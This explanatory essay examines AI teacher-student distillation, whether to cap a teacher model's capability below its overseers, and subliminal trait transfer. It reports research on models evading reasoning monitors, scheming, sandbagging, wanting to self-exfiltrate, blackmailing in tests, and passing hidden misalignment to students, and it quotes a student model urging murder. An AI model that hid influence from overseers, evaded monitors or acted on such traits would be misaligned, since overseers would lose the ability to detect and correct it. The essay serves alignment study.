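# Whether a superintelligent AI teacher can safely train weaker models, and the case for capping the teacher's capability

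## How one model teaches another, and who checks the result

A language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. People used to write nearly all of that text, but other models now write a growing part of it and also grade a model's answers during its training. Engineers call text written by models synthetic data, and they call it distillation when one model learns to imitate another's outputs. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The overseers, who judge whether both models are safe, are people together with whatever tools and trusted models they use.

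AI teachers improve much faster than people do. A teacher far more capable than its overseers might pass on an error or a bad disposition that none of them notices. One proposed answer is a teacher cap, which would bar a teacher from being more capable than the student's overseers, either in general or in the subject it teaches. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on what passes from teacher to student and how much of it anyone can inspect.

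A laboratory may have a large internal model that it does not release, perhaps because it costs too much to run, and use it to write the training data for a smaller model that it sells to the public. A safety team checks both the data and the smaller model. This arrangement is ordinary. *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training language models, describes laboratories that build a large model mainly to help make others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists making smaller and cheaper versions of a flagship model among the normal uses of distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026).

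### What the teacher supplies, and what overseers can read

The simplest thing the internal model can supply is example answers. It answers a large set of questions, and the training process adjusts the student until those answers become likely. For a question s and a teacher's answer u, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) u₁, u₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σⱼ log p(uⱼ | s, u₁…uⱼ₋₁),

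where p is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. The safety team can read every word of this material, in principle. In practice there is too much. By Lambert's figures, a well-known synthetic dataset of 2023, Alpaca, came to about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, to about 10 billion. At three words to four tokens, 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need some 250 years to read the second. So overseers read samples, or have other models do the reading.

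A teacher can also pass on its reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes on the way to an answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that traces can hold information the final answer leaves out, which makes them valuable to a student. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that in an internal OpenAI study, students that learned from exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than students that learned from summaries. Traces also give the safety team more evidence than answers alone, but they are not a full record. In its September 2026 safety overview of the GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI warned that models of this class could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, chiefly when testers told them to.

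With output probabilities, legibility mostly disappears. Before a model writes a token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a student can learn from that whole spread of numbers instead of from the one token the teacher picked. Training then minimises

−Σⱼ Σₖ q(k | s, u₁…uⱼ₋₁) log p(k | s, u₁…uⱼ₋₁),

where q is the teacher's probability for candidate token k and p is the student's. The laboratory can do this because it owns both models; an outsider who copies a rival's model often has only its text. For each position in the text, the overseers would face a list of tens of thousands of numbers. A newer variant, on-policy distillation, goes a step further. The student writes the answer itself, and each token earns a signal equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. Positive values make the token likelier next time.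 All the readable text in the training record is then the student's own, and the teacher's whole influence sits in the numbers. Lambert names Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models that developers trained with new forms of this kind of distillation.

Teachers also judge students' answers. To produce a preference label, the internal model compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and further training pushes the student towards the kind of answer that wins. The safety team can read both answers, but the verdict is a single letter. Some methods provide more text to check. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, the judging model works from written principles that anyone can read, and judges of this kind now commonly write out an explanation before they choose. Machine labels are also much cheaper. Lambert puts a human preference label at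 a dollar or more in 2026 and a label from a frontier model at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little consistent bias, whereas machine labels have little noise and a good deal of bias. This difference matters more for safety than the price does, because a consistent bias may not show in any one label. It shows across many labels, and overseers are likely to find it only if they have some idea which bias to look for.

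Reward scores work similarly, except that the teacher gives a number instead of a choice. It often scores against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for one particular question, which it may well have written itself. Overseers can read the criteria and the score, but they can't see how the teacher got from one to the other unless it explains the score, and then they have to check the explanation too.

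Critiques are easier for overseers to check, because they are written in prose and overseers can compare the answer before and after. They can also have large effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude draft conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, then review each one and rewrite the reply to fit Anthropic's published principles. Models trained on the result misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios, compared with 19% without the final rewrite. Anthropic chose Claude Sonnet 4 to do the writing over Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave in such scenarios. This wasn't a cap on the teacher's capability, but it shows a laboratory choosing a teacher for its conduct rather than its skill.

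Last, the teacher may decide what to teach. Models already write new questions from a few seed examples and filter out answers they rate as poor. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated researchers, AI agents that proposed ways of training ten kinds of misbehaviour out of other models. It called the results early positive signals but had not tested whether the gains survive extensive further training. Overseers can read every item the teacher selects and still miss what it left out or included too often, because those faults appear only in the collection as a whole. Such choices can matter a great deal. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical training in good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

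### Three capability gaps

Three differences in ability are in play in the running example, and discussions of the subject easily slide from one to another.

One model teaches another because the teacher is more capable, and that gap is not dangerous in itself. If the internal model knows more chemistry than the public model but less than the chemists on the safety team, the chemists can catch a bad lesson before it does harm, if they have time to look. Teaching is safer when the overseers understand more than the student, because they can then hope to test the student properly and recognise what they find.

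The worry comes from the gap between the teacher and its overseers. When the internal model is far more capable than the safety team, it can write a lesson whose flaw the team would not recognise even after reading it carefully. This can happen even when the other two gaps look acceptable, because a student well below its overseers may still have learned from material they could not judge. Making the student weaker does not narrow the gap between teacher and overseers, though it may make the student easier to test afterwards.

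Capability varies by subject, though, so one teacher can be ahead of its overseers in algebra and behind them in employment law. Checking is also often easier than doing. A safety team can test software it could never have written, and a proof-checking program can confirm a proof that no one on the team could have found. The gap that matters is between what the teacher can put into the data and what the overseers can detect there with all their tools. Even so, that gap is probably already opening in some subjects. Lambert observes that synthetic data dominates where models have become more reliable than people, which is also where people are least able to correct it by eye.

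### Dispositions as well as skills

Teaching can change how a student model tends to behave as well as what it can do, and researchers have openly used it to change behavior. A flawed lesson could therefore do more harm than making the student worse at a subject like chemistry.

The clearest demonstration comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, roughly 1% of the text consisted of news articles, lecture transcripts, plot summaries and other documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. Other models, including GPT-5 Mini, wrote these documents. The AI behaved well in one version of the documents and badly in another. The researchers then gave each trained model short scenarios with two possible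 actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

A model trained on ordinary data picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI cut this to 9%. The test scenarios matched those in the documents, so the drop might have been mostly recall, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions that no documents covered. Documents about badly behaved AI had a much weaker effect, raising the rate to 51% on the matching questions and leaving it at 40% on the others. The benefit of the good documents lasted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

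These models are small and well behind the frontier, and choosing between two printed options is very different from acting. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) later tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, which was then trained to reason. The effect reappeared on the original multiple-choice questions but was smaller. In realistic conversations and in tasks where the model acted by itself, there was no consistent difference between the model that had read about good AI and the one that had read about bad AI. In conversation, both did at least as well as a model that had read neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made misbehaviour more salient. If so, an overseer would have learned rather little about the student model by reading its training documents.

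Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such effects are fragile. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules instead of chasing profit. After 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice, the model followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the figure dropped to 13%. A safety team that checked 100 examples at random would expect to find about two of these, each an unremarkable decision to hire the cheaper crew. When asked about its values, the altered model endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

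By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues report that training a Claude model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of admirable AI reduced its rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. So the effect extends beyond very small models, but its size and even its direction seem to depend on details that nobody can yet predict well. In all these experiments, people chose the lesson and wanted the result. But a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data with no apparent relation to it, which is called subliminal learning.

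### Superintelligence, and present practice

A superintelligent system would be more capable than the best human experts in practically every intellectual field, including judging other systems' work. If it were a teacher, it would be far ahead of its human overseers on every subject at once. No such teacher exists. The experiments all use models that are ahead of people in some areas and behind in others. They show which routes of influence exist, but how much a superintelligent teacher could influence a student through those routes is a matter for argument.

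Training models on the outputs of stronger ones was routine in 2025 and 2026. Lambert writes that leading models need synthetic data to reach their best performance, and that it has largely replaced example answers written by people. Human preference labels have kept more of their value. In China, a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other records found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. Some developers use another company's model as the teacher. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays an unconfirmed October 2026 report, based on unnamed sources, that two Chinese developers relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's flagship. In such cases, the student's overseers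 cannot examine the teacher at all, and the company overseeing the teacher has no say over the student.

### A reversal of roles in the literature

In research on weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supplies the labels and a stronger model learns from them, which reverses the usual arrangement. The weaker model stands in for people who must supervise a system more capable than they are. Papers in that field often call the weaker model the teacher and the stronger one the student. The word "gap" also changes meaning, since the standard score, performance gap recovered, compares the weaker model's results with the best the stronger one could achieve. Calling the two models the "weak supervisor" and the "strong model" avoids the confusion and lets "teacher" and "student" keep their meaning from the running example, where the student is the less capable model.

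## The argument for a teacher no more capable than the overseers

The case for capping the teacher's capability has four steps:

1. Nobody has verified the teacher's values.
2. Overseers can catch only the influence they understand.
3. The further the teacher is ahead of its overseers, the more of its influence they miss.
4. Therefore the teacher should be no more capable than its overseers.

"Influence" means anything in the teacher's outputs that changes the student, such as a factual error, a habit of judgement or a tendency to deceive. The laboratory in the running example would satisfy the rule only if its safety team, using all its tools, were at least as capable as the internal model in whatever the model was teaching.

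No published text seems to state this rule outright. Its premises come from researchers who were mostly discussing a different question, whether AI systems could take over AI safety work. Different people hold different premises for different reasons, so each premise needs separate scrutiny.

### Do the premises hold?

The claim about the teacher's values is the least controversial. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, explained that one system might sincerely try to help its developers while another behaves the same way but secretly wants to copy itself out of the laboratory. To tell them apart, he wanted separate checks that developers would not train on, such as examining the model's internal workings.

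But nobody has verified the values of weak teachers either, and capping a teacher's capability does not improve its values. If the rest of the argument is right, the cap only makes overseers more likely to notice how bad values affect the lessons.

Even a well-meaning teacher could mislead a student if it were consistently wrong about something. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a similar risk in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that AI agents doing safety research could make systematic errors that nobody detects, and so produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment without any intent to deceive.

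Overseers can catch some influence that they don't understand. A safety team can discover that a student model lies without knowing which lesson taught it to, and the team can discard any lesson that nobody can explain. People can also confirm flaws that they would not have found themselves. Leike's example is a bug in a program, which people often overlook but easily recognise once a second model points it out. But this help has limits. In preliminary experiments that Leike described, people who couldn't program used assistance to look for problems in code, and they didn't know how to ask the right questions.

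Overseers also miss much that they could understand, either because nobody has time to read it or because people are bad judges of it. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for the second kind of case, where there are no clear criteria for success and human judgement is systematically flawed. A teacher at the overseers' own level may well misjudge the evidence in the same way they do, and the mistake would then get through even without a capability gap.

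When a teacher deliberately hides its influence on a student, overseers will probably miss more of it the further the teacher's capability exceeds theirs. Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, argues in *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024) that imposing your will on something much smarter than you is a losing game. He is writing about open conflict with a superintelligent system, but a teacher that hides something in a lesson is also trying to outwit its overseers.

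The claim is much less clear for honest mistakes, because a more capable teacher makes fewer of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one teacher makes 10 errors in every 1,000 lessons and its overseers catch 80% of them, so 2 get through. A far more capable teacher makes only 2 errors, but they are subtler and the overseers catch 10%, so 1.8 get through on average. The subtler errors might be more harmful, however. The claim is secure only where the teacher's influence is deliberate or has a consistent direction that greater skill doesn't correct.

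Even if all the premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. They imply that a small capability lead over the overseers is safer than a large one, but not that a lead of zero is a threshold for safety. It would be one only if overseers as capable as the teacher caught nearly everything that matters, and an older line of work gives reason to doubt that they would.

### Christiano's requirement

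In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed ALBA, a procedure for building capable AI agents in stages while keeping them aligned with what people want. First, a person trains an agent less capable than themselves. Copies of that agent then work together, or work for much longer, to reach better judgements than one copy could reach quickly. This stronger system trains the next agent, which is more capable than the previous agent but less capable than the system that trained it, and the cycle repeats.

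Christiano put the more capable party in charge at every stage because training pushes an agent towards whatever earns reward. If the agent is better at the task than its overseer, it may find bad answers that score well, and the overseer will keep rewarding them. He hoped to make the overseer more capable than the agent and to give it some view of how the agent reached its answer.

Greater ability isn't enough by itself, and this is the problem of informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an output y with true value U(y), and B gives it a reward B(y). The arrangement works if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict any error in it:

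E_A[U(y) − B(y)] = 0 for every output y that A might choose,

where E_A is the average given everything A knows. As far as A can tell, seeking reward and doing what B wants then come to the same thing. According to Arbital, however, it is difficult to meet this condition even when B is smarter than A.

One reason is that an agent may know things about how it produced its output that a judge can't recover from the output alone. Christiano's example is an agent whose task is to make original art. A smarter judge who knows far more about painting may still fail to see that the agent has borrowed from an obscure picture.

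A teacher that writes lessons has a similar advantage. If it has deliberately worked a pattern into them, it knows what the pattern is, while overseers of equal ability must find it among all the patterns that could be there. Safety requires that the overseers would detect every harmful influence the teacher could put into the data. A cap guarantees only that the teacher is no more capable than the overseers. Lowering the teacher's capability probably narrows the range of influences it could introduce, but a teacher that meets the cap may still be able to introduce dangerous ones that the overseers would miss. The cap is therefore a rough proxy for this requirement.

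### What follows for the student

When a teacher grades its student's answers, Christiano's requirement applies directly, and the teacher should be the more capable of the two. Together with the cap, this gives

student ≤ teacher ≤ overseers.

Dearnaley offers a practical reason for the left-hand side of the inequality. He cites evidence that a small model learns well from a larger model's text, whereas a large model tends to degrade when it trains on a smaller one's. The left-hand side also guards against reward exploitation, since a student more capable than its teacher could exploit the teacher's grading. The right-hand side is there because a teacher could slip bad lessons past overseers less capable than itself.

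If this order held, no student could surpass its overseers. If the overseers were people without tools, students would stop at about the level of the best human experts, and possibly well below it in subjects where people judge poorly. These students would not be superintelligent, which some people would count as the rule's main benefit. A developer who wanted a superintelligent model would have to abandon the rule or find better overseers.

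Overseers can in principle become more capable, because their tools and trusted models can improve. A student that has passed its checks can help them judge a slightly more capable teacher, much as in ALBA. Suppose that each student has 90% of its teacher's ability, and that overseers working with the student can check work 30% beyond the student's level. Each round then multiplies the overseers' level by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. If the student's help adds only 5%, the product is 0.945 and the overseers gain nothing. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has a unit for this kind of ability, but the gain from using the student must exceed the loss in training it. The overseers must also be right to trust the student each time, because a bad student would help approve the next teacher.

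### Human level as a starting point

Leike, Dearnaley and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have all favoured using AI systems of roughly human level for safety work, though none of them proposes stopping at that level.

Leike's version was OpenAI's official plan. In 2023 the company announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist. It committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and aimed to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. The team would first build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Part of that researcher's job would be to improve its successor's alignment, which makes it a teacher in the broad sense that it would decide how another model should learn.

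Filan asked how much the words "human-level" mattered. Leike replied that his team could measure how well a model lies coherently, persuades an engineer to leak its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or breaks security to copy itself elsewhere, and compare those results with how much the model helps with research. He didn't think a model was frightening just because it knew more facts than any person. His limit was therefore looser than a teacher cap in harmless subjects and applied mainly to a few dangerous abilities.

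Leike also thought people could judge research of this kind. Training with human feedback relies on people understanding in detail what the system is doing, and he didn't expect that to remain true for superintelligence. But a roughly human-level system would work in ways not wildly different from a person's, and he considered alignment research much easier to evaluate than to produce.

He also saw little need for more capability. Developers could give the system small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and run many copies of it. He estimated that automating 99% of the tasks would multiply research output by about 100, and 99.9% by about 1,000. He was willing to use training methods that left the system less capable than it could have been, because an automated researcher doesn't have to compete with anyone's product.

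Relying on copies weakens the cap, which limits each teacher's capability but not the number of teachers or their speed. A thousand human-level teachers working at machine speed would each meet the cap, but a safety team could not follow what they did. Leike acknowledged that the system would be doing far more than people could look at.

Filan also worried that a system that is creative, can plan, and understands misalignment well enough to solve it might already be dangerous. Building it safely would then require much of the solution in advance. Leike replied that whether useful skills appear before dangerous ones is an empirical question. The value of stopping at human level depends heavily on the answer, which could differ between generations of models.

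OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left the company. Leike said that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic. The plan ended before anyone could find out whether a human-level AI researcher would have been safe.

After the team ended, Anthropic cited Leike and Sutskever's proposal in its August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers. The best method its agents found for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and it beat ideas from experienced human researchers. On this narrow task, the agents were arguably more capable than some of the people who might have overseen them. But people could still check the result against safety benchmarks, which is easier than judging a lesson that no test covers.

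Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), aims for AI that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He uses Leike's term for this, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he stresses that the work doesn't require a superintelligence. He argues that building an alignment MVP can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. It would also supply a lot of fast labour when human researchers may be too few and too slow.

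Carlsmith takes seriously the idea that people could evaluate human-level AI research as they evaluate each other's, because if human researchers could solve alignment unaided, they must be able to recognise a solution. But he points out that people who assess a colleague's work usually also have other evidence that the colleague is trying to do good research and not merely to please them. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so evaluators would have to rely more on the output itself. Equal ability therefore gives people less assurance about an AI's work than about a colleague's, which is a problem for any cap set at equality.

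Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating research that experiments or formal proofs can test than research that people can judge only by thinking it over, as in philosophy. He would automate the testable kind first and use the results to improve oversight of the rest. AI systems that scheme, meaning they covertly pursue power, would make all of this harder, because they might sabotage their work or sandbag, deliberately doing worse research than they could. He supports restraint on capabilities in general, but he doesn't treat human level as a ceiling for automated researchers. He thinks human supervision could in principle still contribute to safety when the researchers are significantly superhuman.

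Dearnaley's proposal is the most relevant here because it concerns training data. He would train a model entirely on text in which AI characters always act for the good of humanity, even when the human characters behave badly. Special markers would separate the AI's words from people's, and software would stop the model from leaving the AI role. He recommends trying this first on AGI, meaning AI of roughly human capacity, or on something weaker. If the resulting model were imperfectly aligned, police and armed forces might still be able to contain it.

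This is a reason to limit the student, since the student would do the damage. It doesn't depend on overseers understanding the lessons, and they couldn't read them all at the scale Dearnaley has in mind. He estimates that an AGI would need up to a quadrillion tokens, roughly ten billion books. Human authors would charge about $100 trillion to write them, while an AGI-level AI that isn't fully aligned could do it for about $40 billion, including several rounds of machine review. At the reading speed assumed earlier for OpenThoughts 3, one person would need about 25 million years to read it all. He expects superintelligence to require better text than people can easily produce, so his teachers would eventually exceed any cap set at human level.

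### Four objections

Some critics would say that a well-aligned teacher needs no cap, and they would be right. If the internal model's goals match its developers' goals, its superior ability is an advantage, and limiting it only makes the lessons worse. But it is difficult to know when the goals match.

Dearnaley thinks developers needn't align the teacher perfectly. A system that mostly cares about humanity's well-being can understand that its makers intended this, and it will want its successor to care more reliably than it does. Each generation would then correct some faults of the one before. He believes this process can start with any AI that is close enough to aligned and clever enough to follow the argument. When he tried the argument on GPT-4, the model knew all the relevant facts and could usually combine two or three of them for a single step, but it made occasional mistakes and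 couldn't follow the whole argument. He expects any AGI to be able to, though he leaves open how reliably.

A commenter on Dearnaley's post objected that people make systematic errors when they write training data, and will keep making them even with AI help. An AI that has learned those errors as truth is also less likely than usual to help find them. Shared errors undermine one of Dearnaley's safeguards, having several models check each other. If each of three models acts well 99% of the time and they fail independently, a majority goes wrong in only about 0.03% of cases. If they all learned the same error from the same data, they fail together, and the majority goes wrong in 1% of cases. Dearnaley accepted the point about shared errors, but replied that the same problem affects every method that relies on human feedback, and that the first generation only needs to be good enough to want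 to improve.

That reply leaves overseers having to judge whether a teacher is good enough. A teacher that is nearly aligned and one that only pretends to be could make the same promises about their successors and behave alike in every test the overseers think of. The same process would then have opposite results, because the pretender would shape its successors to suit its own ends. Leike warned that a deceptive system might present research that gives it more power once people act on it. Bowkis and colleagues hold that no one can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI. If they are right, overseers can't find out which kind of teacher they have by inspecting its values.

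Overseers might do better to establish near-alignment while the teacher is still at their own level, then rely on self-correction as its capability grows. This is close to what Dearnaley recommends, and it would make the cap temporary. It assumes that values which look sound at human level stay sound as ability grows. Another commenter doubted this because a system's alignment may drift as it reflects and learns by itself. This objection to a permanent cap therefore succeeds for a teacher whose alignment has been verified, but it gives little reason to lift the cap from a teacher whose alignment is in doubt.

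If training data is easier to check than to produce, overseers could safely use a teacher somewhat more capable than they are, and capping the teacher at their level would be needlessly strict. Leike's hopes depend largely on checking being easier, and methods such as debate between models and machine-written critiques try to make it easier still. How well they work probably varies a lot by subject.

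The safety team might also be able to inspect a weak student directly. It could ignore the internal model's lessons and test the resulting public model, which by assumption is less capable than the team. The teacher's ability would then matter much less, provided the tests reveal whatever the student has learned, including behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

The remaining objection is that hidden influence may not depend on the teacher's capability. Anthropic reports that a student can acquire a teacher's preference for owls from sequences of numbers, but only when both start from the same base model. In such a case, capping the teacher's capability would not address the cause, and a teacher much less capable than its overseers could still pass on a trait that none of them sees in the data.

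## Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first reported the owl experiment. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, and several groups have tried to find out why the effect occurs and how widely it applies.

### An owl preference in a list of numbers

The teacher and student are copies of one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the main experiment. The researchers give the teacher a love of owls through a system prompt, which is an instruction that precedes every conversation, or through fine-tuning, a short further round of training. They then ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and it gives answers such as 285, 574, 384. A filter removes every answer that breaks the required format, so no words get through. The researchers train the student on the remaining numbers without showing it the instruction about owls. They then ask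 it to name its favourite animal, wording the question in many different ways.

The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The control is needed because further training on any data can slightly change a model's preferences.

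Cloud and colleagues looked for signs of the owl trait in the numbers. They asked language models to classify the data, tested whether a model could pick up the trait by reading examples, and inspected many examples by hand. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. In a later replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

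Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student in this way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number sequences it generated, but a student trained on the rest still became misaligned. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that looked harmless and reached the right answer. Students of the misaligned teacher gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while students trained on the same kind of material from aligned teachers did not. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one student gave the reply that Live Science used as the title of its article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

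The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were built from different models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most pairs of different OpenAI models showed no effect either. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The numbers therefore seem to contain a pattern that affects only models closely related to the teacher, not a general code for owls that any capable model could learn.

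### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that when teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The argument is short when training minimises squared error, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives its core in much this form.

Let θ₀ stand for the shared starting weights and Δ for the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait. For the inputs in the training data, f(θ) is the list of outputs from a model with weights θ. J is a table of sensitivities, which records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about

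f(θ₀ + Δ) − f(θ₀) ≈ JΔ.

The student starts at θ₀, and training shrinks half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's:

L(θ) = ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + Δ)‖².

At the starting point the gradient of this loss, the direction in which it rises fastest, is about −JᵀJΔ. Training takes a small step of size η the opposite way:

s = ηJᵀJΔ.

To compare this step with the teacher's own change, multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. This inner product is positive when the two point broadly the same way and negative when they point apart. Here it is

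Δ · s = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0,

because a squared length can't be negative. It is zero only if JΔ is zero, which means that the training inputs reveal nothing of the teacher's change. And if the teacher's change was itself a training step towards loving owls, any step with a positive inner product also makes the student slightly better at the owl objective, even though no owl appears in its data.

For example, a model might have two weights and one output, whose sensitivities to the weights are (1, 2). If the teacher's weights change by (3, −1), its output rises by 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1. To raise its own output, the student changes its weights by (1, 2) when η = 1. The inner product of the two changes is 3×1 + (−1)×2 = 1, which is positive, so the student has moved slightly towards the teacher. But the changes are about 82 degrees apart, and the student has raised the second weight where the teacher lowered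 it. If the teacher's change had been (2, −1), its output would have stayed the same and the student would have learned nothing.

Suppose instead that the student is a different model that gives the same output at the start but has sensitivities of (−1, 1). The gap is still 1, so the student moves along (−1, 1). The inner product with the teacher's change is −3 − 1 = −4, so the student moves away from the teacher. Without shared starting weights, the inner product can be positive or negative, and in real models of different designs, the weights don't even correspond to each other.

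The derivation does not depend on the subject of the data or the ability of either model, which counts against the idea that a teacher cap would close this channel. However, it covers only a single small step and does not predict the size of the effect. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, whereas the owl teacher had only a prompt.

### Many small pushes

A real training run takes many steps, and after the first, the student no longer has the weights that the theorem assumes. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested training over many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had one output for each digit and three spare outputs that stood for nothing. The teacher learned to read digits. The student, with the same starting weights, learned only to match the teacher's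 three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then read real digits with 55% accuracy on average, where guessing gives 10%.

During this training, the student's steps pointed towards better digit reading about 78% of the time. The average tilt was tiny, with a cosine of 0.0075, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the teacher's spare outputs as well as before. A very slight bias, repeated over a whole run, had therefore produced nearly all of the student's digit-reading ability. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) calls this accumulation "trait-direction drift" and states that the trait is sure to grow if the pushes towards it add up to more than the net effect of everything else along that direction. If the teacher and student are different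 models, the teacher's bias must also push the student towards the same trait, which only experiment can check.

Zhang and Chen found that the transfer can weaken in two ways. First, if the teacher has moved too far from the shared starting point, the sensitivities change along the way, and the student can match the teacher's outputs without copying its trait. Second, the data may contain too little information about the trait. In one test, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, while the student saw only handwritten digits and the teacher's ten digit outputs. A narrow, ordinary network reproduced about 41% of the teacher's confusion, and two networks of a type commonly used for images reproduced practically none. Simulated quantum networks, the main subject of the work, reproduced 95%. The theorem still holds in such cases, but the quantity it guarantees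 to be non-negative may be too small to matter.

### What the student learns

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-supported explanation of how this happens in language models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can shift the model's behaviour towards a trait. The researchers measured the average shift in the teacher's activations caused by a prompt such as "You love cats", and the shift in the student's activations caused by training on numbers the teacher generated. The two shifts pointed in similar directions.

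They also intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, students trained on its numbers no longer picked up the trait. When they removed the prompt and added only the vector, students did pick it up. Undoing the learned shift in the student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. This helps connect the theorem to the prompted teacher, since a prompt that works like a fixed addition to the activations resembles a small change in the network itself.

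If the account is right, a preference should also pass through numbers better when the teacher's vector can directly shift the original model's preference more. Across 16 animals, the two effects had a correlation of 0.75. Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect, including raccoons and frogs, did not transfer at all. Different models represent the same idea along different directions, which would explain why transfer fails between different base models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a related hypothesis, that the student can trace an odd pattern of numbers back to the bias behind it only if the student shares the teacher's structures that turned the bias into the pattern.

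These results depend heavily on how developers train the student. Most experiments with openly available models use LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two thin tables of numbers, r is the rank, which limits how complex the addition can be, and α sets its strength. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect peaks at certain ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles in one Qwen model) and disappears when all the weights can change. Blank and colleagues likewise saw traits transfer only under low-rank training. They also needed an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. Under plain gradient descent, the very method that the theorem describes, a few weights with outsized gradients drowned the signal.

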